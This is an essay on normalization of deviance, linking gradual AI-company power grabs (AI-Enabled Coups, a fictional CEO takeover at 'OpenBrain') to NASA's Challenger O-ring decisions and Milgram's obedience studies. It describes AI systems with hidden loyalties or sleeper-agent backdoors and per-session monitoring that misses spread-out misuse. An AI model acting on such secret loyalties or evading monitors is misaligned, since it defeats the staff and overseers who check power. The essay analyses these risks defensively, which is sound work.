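# Normalization of deviance at AI companies and whether staff would recognize a gradual power grab

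## Why a power grab inside an AI company might be gradual, and why staff matter

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept as normal what it would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in her study of how NASA came to accept a known danger in the space shuttle. Researchers who study advanced AI worry that the leaders of an AI company might use its systems to take power that nobody granted them. If employees judge each new practice against the previous one, leaders who wanted illegitimate power could move toward it in steps that each look ordinary, and employees, who are best placed to object, might never find the moment to do so.

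A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control that the law and the organization's own rules do not allow them, and to escape the checks on that control. Ambition, hard bargaining with a board and lobbying a legislature do not qualify. The definition includes escaping checks because laws and company rules have gaps. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research institute Forethought, points out that some acts that would help a coup may break no law. A leader might also get a rule changed before acting. That leader would be following the rules on any given day, and only the loss of checks over the whole period would reveal the attempt.

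Davidson drew a related contrast between military and executive coups in August 2025, on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. In a military coup, officers abruptly seize key buildings and announce that they have won. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela, and observers find it hard to name the day the old order ended. Davidson also described a "corporate coup" by an AI company, which he called more speculative because the nearest precedents are cases such as the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country.

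Davidson thinks a company leader who told the whole staff about a plan to seize power and asked them to keep quiet would fail, because employees live in the wider society and would talk about something so remarkable. The leader would have to hide the plan or take a series of steps that each had a respectable justification. The leader might also start without a plan. Forethought argues that executives have everyday reasons to want AI that obeys them, whether or not they later intend to seize power, and that many people who would seize power might do so only if an easy opportunity came up. Early steps could therefore be innocent, and the people defending them could be sincere.

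### Why leaders have needed their staff

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up the traditional limit on tyranny as "No person rules alone." A dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can work slowly or refuse. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar applied the point to any very large undertaking, whether launching a coup or running Amazon. She said that it takes many willing people, and that their willingness limits how extreme the project can be.

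AI companies have worked under the same limit. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that hundreds of people helped develop a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone who wanted to make the model serve a private interest would have had to get past those people, who might have noticed and reported it.

Leaders in that position need their staff to do the work and keep quiet about it. A company with hundreds of engineers can usually manage without one who refuses to work on a scheme, but one person's credible report to a board, a regulator or a newspaper may be enough to stop it. Each additional person who must know about the scheme makes such a report more likely.

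People who stay silent can also mislead one another about how much support a power grab has. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. One common tactic is to assemble the senior officers, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support, and a minority can prevail over a majority that privately disapproves. The parallel with AI companies is loose because software engineers don't face armed force, but objectors there will also underestimate their numbers if they don't know about one another. Davidson's example of the opposite outcome is Ghana, where soldiers took power and later gave it up because discontent had spread so widely through society.

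Staff have never been a complete safeguard, and Davidson thinks that few other checks on AI company chief executives work well in practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw the problem early. He wrote in an email, included in court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence. He argued against any structure in which one person could become a dictator if they chose to.

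### How AI could reduce the number of people who must go along

Forethought's report names three risk factors: AI loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared, able to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack.

AI with a singular loyalty openly follows the instructions of one person or a small group. It removes the need for other people's labor, so they lose the chance to refuse orders. Forethought illustrates this with an invented company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses because it says these would hurt productivity. The company now has an AI workforce that will carry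 out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including orders that could later make a coup possible. This can happen without anyone in the dispute thinking about coups, because the disagreement appears to be about productivity.

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users and the law while advancing one person's interests. The leader still relies on other people, but they no longer know what they are helping with. Colleagues test the system in good faith, customers buy it and governments install it. To show that the idea is more than speculation, Forethought cites laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden behavior. Davidson was more cautious about the near term. In 2025 he thought that models were too unreliable for anyone to hide a sophisticated loyalty in them, and that a company that tried would have to worry that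 better tests might expose it years later.

Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities that others cannot match. A leader with such access no longer needs human strategists, lawyers or weapons designers, any of whom might become a witness. Davidson estimated that a leader who quietly diverted 1% of the computing power behind such systems could have the equivalent of a million able people working out how to seize power. Executives could ask for sole use of the best models, citing security or productivity, and Forethought expects employees would struggle to stop them even if they wanted to. Companies already use models internally before release, so outsiders might not know what those models could do.

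The factors reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce could build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, and exclusive access would make those loyalties harder for anyone else to find. In Forethought's longest illustration, the head of a fictional national AI project gradually replaces his human researchers with systems that obey only him. The staff lose their ability to refuse along with their jobs, rather than in a confrontation with him.

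This limits how long staff will have influence. While a company still needs hundreds of people to build a model, a leader has to win them over, mislead them or bring them along slowly. Once the company no longer needs them, the leader has much less reason to be gradual and could move quickly. Forethought therefore wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and it recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers. Davidson suggests that companies automate team by team, with people still overseeing each team's work, so that the whole AI workforce never reports to one person.

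### A scenario from the employees' side

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes how little a leader might need to ask of others. The same group produced *AI 2027*, an earlier set of scenarios about rapid AI progress. Kastner's story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company far ahead of its rivals, whose chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. Kastner assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power and leaves readers to judge how plausible that is.

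By the summer of 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and few people still watch the work. The chief executive does not dare tell his engineers what he wants, because the request might be treasonous, but he hardly needs them. He already has many administrative permissions, some of which he collected over the previous month in case he decided to act. He asks a few submissive employees to discreetly grant him the rest. They work on the security team and the alignment team, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He tells them the access is for a confidential investigation into insider threats, meaning people within the company who might spy on it or sabotage it. This is believable because OpenBrain recently discovered Chinese spies.

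An employee who received that request would have had little cause for alarm. The spies were real, and a chief executive can plausibly ask for access during an investigation. The investigation also explains why nobody should discuss the request. This secrecy does the most damage, because an uneasy employee's simplest check is to ask someone on another team whether the request makes sense. Such conversations have mostly stopped at OpenBrain, which Kastner describes as full of paranoia and confusion, with secrecy and the fear of spies keeping teams from talking to each other. An employee could know about one grant of access but have no way to put it together with the permissions the chief executive already held, and nobody else in the company sees that anything has changed.

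The deception is quick, but it works because of existing conditions. Security had never become a top priority at OpenBrain because people worried that it would slow progress. Kastner notes that a more mature organization would have limited even its chief executive to the access he needed for his job, and would have required several people to approve any further access. The scenario therefore illustrates isolation and a false reason better than it illustrates habituation, since the leader misled employees who had not grown used to handing over more and more secret access.

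Kastner also considers versions with willing helpers. A chief executive might recruit the heads of security and alignment, or a group of devoted junior staff. If staff admired the leader enough and the most likely whistleblowers had already lost their influence, much of the plot could happen almost openly.

Isolating teams can help prevent a power grab, but it can also make one harder to notice. Davidson recommends some separation inside AI companies, because a person with access to every stage of a model's development can also defeat the checks on it. In the story, however, separation at OpenBrain keeps employees from comparing what they know. A company could avoid this problem by dividing the power to change a system while letting employees on different teams discuss what they have been asked to do. But a company under pressure from spies and rivals may well restrict both access and discussion.

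Kastner assumes that the employees are submissive, so the scenario cannot show what real employees would do. Estimates of how likely such a takeover is also need caution. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems do not seize control themselves, and they call these numbers guesses. The chance would be lower without that condition, and higher if takeovers by small groups were counted. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". That estimate includes coups by heads of state, so it does not confirm the AI Futures Project estimates.

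### Recognition and resistance

Recognizing that a step is part of a power grab is different from resisting it by objecting, refusing, resigning or reporting. The OpenBrain employees don't recognize the power grab, so they never have to decide whether to resist it. Kastner mentions another route, in which a chief executive shapes the AI to be loyal to him without fully hiding it, and the people who notice are either loyal to him or feel powerless to intervene. More information would have helped the OpenBrain employees, but it would do little for people who already understand what is happening and believe they are alone.

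Qureshi and Hadshar draw the same distinction for society at large, between noticing an extreme concentration of power and being able to resist it. Noticing is hard partly because the beginning of a permanent shift in power can look like ordinary corruption. Resistance may weaken because the shift makes many influential people richer. Employees who own shares in their company might resist less for the same reason.

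In its discussion of automated monitoring, Forethought says that some misuse of AI to prepare for a coup would look like legal activity such as lobbying, and that some patterns might show up only across many sessions of use. A reviewer who examined one session at a time could approve all of them. Employees who judge one request at a time have much the same problem, and they may also have no record of the earlier requests.

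Davidson considers it quite likely that the leaders of AI companies will want to increase their own power at the margin, though he does not claim that they are planning a coup. He thinks an executive is less likely to do something egregious, such as ordering staff to give an AI a secret loyalty, which might be "a step too far". He recommends that companies build a culture in which colleagues do not suspect each other of such plans but stay vigilant anyway. He also finds the word "coup" unhelpful in many settings because it seems to accuse individuals. He prefers "system integrity", which means that a system does what its makers say it does and that nobody has tampered with it.

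The hardest case is one where leaders take only marginal steps, each for a reason a sensible colleague could accept. Davidson's contrast between marginal and egregious steps leaves open whether any of these steps would alarm staff enough to make them act. He urges employees to decide in advance when they would blow the whistle, by asking themselves "what's going to be my line?" This works only if they still recognize the line when they reach it and have not moved it in the meantime.

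## How NASA came to accept a known danger

Engineers and managers at NASA moved a line of this kind several times between 1981 and 1986, and left written records of it. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the people responsible for the boosters had known about damage to these joints for years. Diane Vaughan reexamined the Commission's documents and explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how people who took safety seriously came to regard the damage as normal.

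Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, stacking each one from steel segments. A primary rubber O-ring sealed each joint, with a secondary O-ring as a backup. A layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from both. As their original baseline, Thiokol and NASA expected that the gas would not touch the rings at all.

In a 1977 test, before the shuttle first flew, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, could pull the metal away from the secondary ring. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief, John Miller, sent objections to a superior in 1978 and 1979. Investigators later found no reply, and Thiokol kept the design.

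### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps. A signal of danger appears. Someone in authority officially acknowledges that the risk may have grown. Engineers review the evidence, managers officially accept the risk, and NASA launches. If the shuttle returns safely, the flight becomes evidence for the next review, so that review starts from a more permissive baseline.

The response to flight 41-B, in February 1984, followed all five steps. Inspectors found that gas had eroded primary rings in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system. Thiokol then calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. On March 30, NASA headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion."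 That flight, 41-C, launched a week later and returned safely with another eroded ring. NASA was now planning for damage that nobody had expected to see, with a margin of about 5% between the predicted maximum and the tested limit.

Some warning signs got little attention. The first O-ring erosion in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, in 1981. It was also the deepest erosion anyone ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint, which crews assemble at the launch site. Nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the next launch, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number.

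The table below lists the main entries in the record that the Rogers Commission compiled. Temperatures are for the joint at launch. A nozzle joint connects the booster's case to its exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | Date | Joint temperature | Damage | What NASA did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Did not discuss it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
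| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted erosion, with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion in both boosters, soot past primary rings, and the first heat effect on a secondary ring | Judged the risk acceptable |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 75°F | In a nozzle joint, 0.171 inches of erosion on the primary ring, which never sealed, and 0.032 inches on the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
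| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle erosion, and gas past primary rings in two field joints | Did not mention it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Launched Challenger 16 days later |
| 51-L (Challenger) | January 28, 1986 | 31°F | Failure of a field joint in the right booster | |

Flight 51-C worried Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, more than anything before it. Hot gas had blown past a primary ring before the ring sealed and had blackened the grease behind it. In February 1985, Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but still called the condition acceptable. The 18-page Marshall briefing described the damage as consistent with earlier data. Headquarters received a single chart that did not mention temperature. Its justification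 was the 1984 review of flight 41-C, which had loosened the standard and now served as the standard.

That spring Thiokol measured how cold affected its rubber rings. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The damage on flight 51-B was almost twice the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said the prediction applied only when the primary ring sealed, and this one never sealed. Engineers concluded that putty had hidden the faulty seal during a leak check before launch, and that a check at higher air pressure would catch the fault next time. Mulloy also placed a launch constraint on later flights, which under Marshall's rules held up each launch until engineers had resolved the problem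 or had good reason to think it would not recur on that flight. He waived the constraint each time. He testified that the constraint required managers to ask whether the latest damage was still "within our experience base". Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the field joints.

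The stronger leak check made joint damage more likely, because air forced through the joint blew holes in the putty. During ignition, those holes focused jets of hot gas on the primary ring. At the lower pressures NASA used first, inspectors found one damaged field joint in nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of all missions had field-joint damage. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as NASA raised the test pressure. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA said they had known the check could make erosion more likely, but they wanted to be sure it was testing the ring and not the putty.

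Robert Hotz, another commissioner, suggested to Mulloy that NASA had accepted more damage for flight as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that this had happened in the case where the primary ring failed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, also a commissioner, compared the process to Russian roulette. He said that when a shuttle flew with erosion and nothing happened, people felt able to lower the standard a little because they "got away with it last time".

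### Belief, production and structural secrecy

Vaughan gives three causes for this pattern. One, which she calls the production of culture, is that a working group creates its own shared understanding of what is normal. The engineers and managers responsible for the joint used methods they respected to analyze each problem, and decided that the risk was acceptable. They then interpreted new damage in light of those earlier decisions.

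The shared belief that the joint had a working backup seal could persist even after a formal decision against it. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had rotated, and moved the joint from category 1R (critical parts with a backup) to category 1 (critical parts without one). Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one working seal, later told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." Some documents at both organizations kept the old label long afterward. Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions because tests indicated that the rings stayed in contact with the metal during the first 0.17 seconds of ignition.

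Vaughan calls the wider assumptions that made such decisions feel proper the "culture of production." Aerospace engineers assumed that new technology has flaws, that schedules and budgets limit what they can fix, and that following procedure is part of doing the job well. Production pressure could shape their judgment without anyone ordering them to cut corners.

The record contains much evidence of this pressure. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely because it was the cheapest bidder, although evaluators ranked it fourth of four on design and development. In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a backup seal less than a week before a launch. Two shuttle officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied that the waiver was connected to the launch.

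In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, even though nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before the Challenger launch. The launch constraint therefore never came up in the flight's readiness review.

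Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. NASA certified each launch through four levels of review, from the contractor up to headquarters, and people at each level condensed what they passed on. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, found after the accident that Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never went through the reporting system that might have alerted him. He and the other senior officials did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. The Rogers Commission placed more blame on Marshall's managers, saying they tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors.

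Missing information only partly explains why NASA continued the shuttle flights. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed senior people at headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion, and the Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. But the briefers also passed on the working group's belief that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters did not stop the flights.

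### The night before the launch

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, Winter 2025–26), she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers" who broke rules under production pressure. After reading the original records, she came to think that the Commission had misunderstood the managers' language and therefore how they made decisions. At NASA, for example, a waiver was a formal procedure within the rules, though to an outsider the word sounds like permission to break one. Vaughan concluded that managers had consistently followed NASA's decision-making process, and that this process had led them to accept the danger.

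Her hardest case is the teleconference on January 27, 1986. Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties overnight. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones.

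Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. He had asked for more test data months earlier but did not have it. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past primary rings at 75°F, on flight 61-A, so cold did not seem to be the deciding factor. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers reversed the recommendation. When Thiokol rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

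Lund later tried to explain his change of mind to the Rogers Commission. He said Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. Lund realized only several days later that the burden of proof had reversed, and told the commissioners, "I should have detected that, but I did not."

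When data are inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The same gap in the evidence that delays a launch when engineers must show it is safe lets the launch go ahead when they must show it is dangerous. Thiokol's data were inconclusive because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Earlier successes made it easier to miss that the burden of proof had been reversed, since flying with some damage had become routine and stopping now seemed to require a special reason.

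Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch used the loosened standard. Their proposed minimum temperature of 53°F came from flight 51-C, on which hot gas had blown past two primary rings in field joints. The original standard classed that as a failure of the seals, but by January 1986 the flight marked the edge of acceptable experience.

In Vaughan's reading, the managers followed NASA's norms that night. They asked for the quantified evidence that both organizations normally demanded, and they settled a technical disagreement through the usual chain of command. Boisjoly's argument, based on his inspection of blackened grease, carried little weight under those norms, even though he was right about what the grease meant.

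### Columbia and the wider evidence

NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way on February 1, 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off Columbia's fuel tank and punctured the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that NASA had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. Managers first classified these losses as in-flight anomalies, then downgraded them to a lesser category only months before the accident.

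The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's view that the organization's habits mattered more than the character of a few managers, because the same agency had accepted a different defect after years of flights that returned safely. The accident is less useful as an independent test of her theory, because the board that investigated it asked Vaughan to take part, and her theory may have influenced what investigators looked for. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA luncheon after the board published its report, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again." NASA has since given a larger role to reviewers outside its programs' chain of command.

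Dillon and colleagues, whose 2013 work the review summarizes, counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission and found that the number fell in the years before each disaster. They think this was probably because NASA stopped reporting familiar problems rather than because it solved them, although the counts alone are not enough to tell.

Researchers have applied Vaughan's concept far beyond spaceflight, and Barkett and colleagues have applied it to AI developers. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for studies of the concept in high-risk industries and kept 33, of which 14 concerned healthcare. The studies repeatedly linked the process to production pressure, workplace culture, dulled perception of risk and the absence of bad consequences. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search could find only papers that already used the concept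 or a closely related one, and most were conceptual essays or studies of accidents. Twenty-one relied on secondary data, and several of the others were case studies. One researcher coded all the material, the team did not grade the quality of the studies, and nobody has tested the resulting model.

A few of the 33 studies observed or interviewed people at work. Experienced pilots told Paletz and colleagues that they had become used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. Naweed and colleagues found that train drivers under pressure to run on time had gradually changed how they interpreted signals, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. These small studies suggest that normalization of deviance happens outside famous disasters, but they do not establish how often or why. Sedlar and colleagues call for experiments that vary one factor at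 a time.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Unlike anyone who reads the O-ring memos today, NASA's staff did not know which of the shuttle's many problems would destroy it. Weeks testified that people in the program had considered the boosters among their smallest worries. The damage also did not get steadily worse. The deepest erosion in a field joint came on the second flight, and gas leaked past rings on warm days as well as cold ones. To avoid hindsight, Vaughan used documents from the time to reconstruct what people knew and believed when they made each decision.

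Even without hindsight, NASA and Thiokol could have checked all the flights for a link between temperature and O-ring damage. They already had the figures, but on the eve of the launch managers looked only at flights that had suffered damage. The Rogers Commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with O-rings at 63°F or below, a small sample, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

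A second weakness is that researchers usually study normalization of deviance by starting from an accident and working backward. They nearly always find warnings that somebody accepted, but they rarely count the warnings that organizations accepted without harm. The Air Force's Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol based its design, is an example. George Morefield, an engineer who knew the Titan's history, told Mulloy in 1984 that gas had routinely broken through the putty and reached the O-rings in ground tests, yet more than a thousand of the rocket's joints had flown without a failure. Organizations have to revise their expectations as they learn, and sometimes the original standard was too strict. Vaughan's theory explains how people can come to accept a real danger, but they cannot use it to identify in advance which accepted deviations are dangerous.

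The engineers' testimony is harder to reconcile with her account. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers testified that they had discussed problems with the joints for years, and that managers rejected their call for a delay. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the company might lose a flight. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!", and he later believed that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it solved the problem. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

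Vaughan acknowledges that managers overruled engineers, but she argues that they did so openly, under rules both sides recognized, and without believing that they were sending the crew to their deaths. Most of the engineers had also accepted erosion for years before they objected to this launch. Four decades later, she still defends her book's statement that mistakes "are socially organized and systematically produced." The evidence for that is strong for the years when NASA and Thiokol gradually widened the limits on erosion, but weaker for the final night, when several engineers recognized the danger and argued for a delay.

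## Why people who agree to a small step often take the next

Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch but kept quiet once their managers had overruled them, so a lack of information cannot explain their silence. Social psychologists have studied a similar puzzle since the early 1960s, when Stanley Milgram had an experimenter ask volunteers to hurt a stranger slightly more each time. His experiments are the best-known evidence about incremental escalation, a series of requests or changes that are each slightly larger than the last. They show that many people will keep going under instruction, but it is much less certain that people kept going because the steps were small.

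### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man drew lots with an accomplice posing as a second volunteer, and the draw was rigged so that the real volunteer was always the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to test him on pairs of words and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer.

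The shock generator had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received a shock, but each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts, and almost all believed the learner's shocks were real. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to move one switch higher. If he balked, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if he still refused.

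At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to the final 450-volt shock. The 14 Yale psychology students he had asked to predict the result expected, on average, that about 1% would go that far. The experimenter had told the men that they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened, so they had little to lose by stopping. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled and stuttered. An observer watched one businessman mutter "Oh God, let's stop it" and then continue to the last switch.

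The teachers also had to announce each voltage aloud before they gave the shock. People can fail to notice a gradual change, but these men recognized that the shocks were getting worse and did not resist.

### The argument from small steps

In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert proposed that the graduated series of shock switches explained much of the obedience in Milgram's experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) summarizes his reasoning. The first switch does little more than signal to the learner that he made a mistake, so almost anyone will press it. The second is only slightly stronger, so a person who pressed the first has no obvious reason to refuse, and the same is true of every later switch.

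The steps also get proportionally smaller. Moving from 15 to 30 volts doubles the shock, while moving from 435 to 450 adds about 3%. A teacher who wants to stop at 225 volts has to explain why 225 is wrong if 210 was not, and no answer based on voltage alone is convincing.

Stopping also becomes harder as the series goes on. If the next shock is wrong, the last one probably was too, so a teacher who refuses has to face the likelihood that he has already done wrong. He can put that off by continuing. Milgram's teachers had already gone up to 105 volts in a practice round before they started again at 15 volts for the real test.

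An employee who has approved one exception to a safety review has set a precedent. If a manager then asks for a slightly larger exception, the employee cannot easily object without admitting that the first approval was a mistake.

### Where people stopped

Nobody in the 1963 experiment stopped before 300 volts, although the labels on the panel had changed four times by then, from "Slight" through to "Intense". Five men refused to go beyond 300 volts, when the learner first pounded on the wall. Four more stopped after one further shock, and the other five who refused stopped between 330 and 375 volts. This pattern suggests that the size of the shock was not what mattered. If it had been, refusals should have spread out along the panel or clustered where the labels changed.

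In later versions of Milgram's experiment, the learner complained aloud, and at 150 volts he first asked to be let out. Dominic Packer compared eight of Milgram's experiments in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts in all eight. Experiments with more refusals at 150 volts also had lower obedience overall, and no other voltage showed this relationship. Refusals did not increase as the learner expressed more pain. Packer concluded that the people who disobeyed thought the learner's right to end the experiment outweighed the experimenter's orders.

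The learner first protested at 300 volts in one design and at 150 in the other, and the most common stopping point shifted with the protest. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but their switches were identical, so differences in voltage cannot explain the shift. The teacher begins by giving unpleasant shocks to someone who agreed to take part, but once the learner asks to leave, he is holding someone against their will. That is a different kind of act, so it gives him a reason to stop at that switch rather than the one before, which the small increases in voltage had not done.

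In 2009, Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, ran a partial replication of Milgram's experiment that stopped after the learner's protest at 150 volts, according to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*. He chose that point because 79% of the people who went past it in Milgram's version had continued to the end. In Burger's study, 70% were ready to go on after the protest, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. Alan Elms, who had worked with Milgram on the original research, thought the shortened procedure was useful, but objected in *Obedience Lite* (2016) that it removed much of the stress that made Milgram's findings apply to destructive obedience in the real world.

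Polish researchers have used a version that stops at the same switch but omits the learner's demand to be released. In one of their studies, 90% of 80 participants pressed all ten switches (Medical Xpress, 2017). This fits the idea that the demand matters, although the Polish figure includes everyone who pressed the tenth switch, while Burger's includes only people prepared to go beyond it.

The sociologist Hollander studied transcripts of 117 of Milgram's recorded sessions and found that people who eventually refused had begun to resist earlier and in more varied ways than those who obeyed, according to UW-Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*. The obedient participants had resisted too, and his colleague Douglas Maynard said that they "really worked to counter what was coming at them." When Burger's team analyzed what participants said, those who expressed worry about the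 learner needed more prompting but were just as likely as others to continue past 150 volts, the British Psychological Society reported. People who said they felt responsible for what was happening were more likely to stop.

### Testing whether the steps matter

A clean test of Gilbert's idea would compare small steps with large ones and keep everything else the same, which Milgram never did. Grzyb and Dolinski came closest in 2016, when they compared a graduated series with a single serious shock. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Gilbert's explanation empirically. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020) reports two more studies in which they tested it, and their 2025 paper lists it as one of several competing explanations. No experiment appears to have shown that smaller steps, with all else equal, make people more obedient.

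This may be partly a measurement problem. Ethics boards now don't let researchers go past the tenth switch, and around nine in ten people in the Polish studies get there. When nearly everyone obeys, any increase in obedience from small steps is hard to detect. Gilbert's argument also applies most strongly to the later switches, which researchers can no longer test.

Milgram's own variations show that small steps alone are not enough to make people continue. In one variation, teachers had the same panel with the same 15-volt steps but could choose the shock level themselves, and only 2.5% used every switch. The table lists that result alongside figures from Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook summary.

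| Condition | Share who went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Teacher hears nothing from the learner (pilot study) | 100% |
| Another person presses the switch while the teacher does a related task | 92.5% |
| Learner pounds on the wall at 300 volts | 65% |
| Learner protests aloud, with growing intensity | 62.5% |
| Experiment takes place in an ordinary office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut | 47.5% |
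| Teacher and learner are in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 2.5% |

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. It identified eight influences on the result, including how directive and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he stood, whether others in the room urged the teacher to disobey, and how close the teacher was to the learner. Haslam and Perry write in *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* (The Conversation) that the strongest influence was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the shocks. The analysis could not test the effect of step size because it was the same in every condition.

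### Belief in the project, or fear of a scene

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher disagree. In their account, which they call "engaged followership", participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and believed the unpleasant work served a worthwhile purpose.

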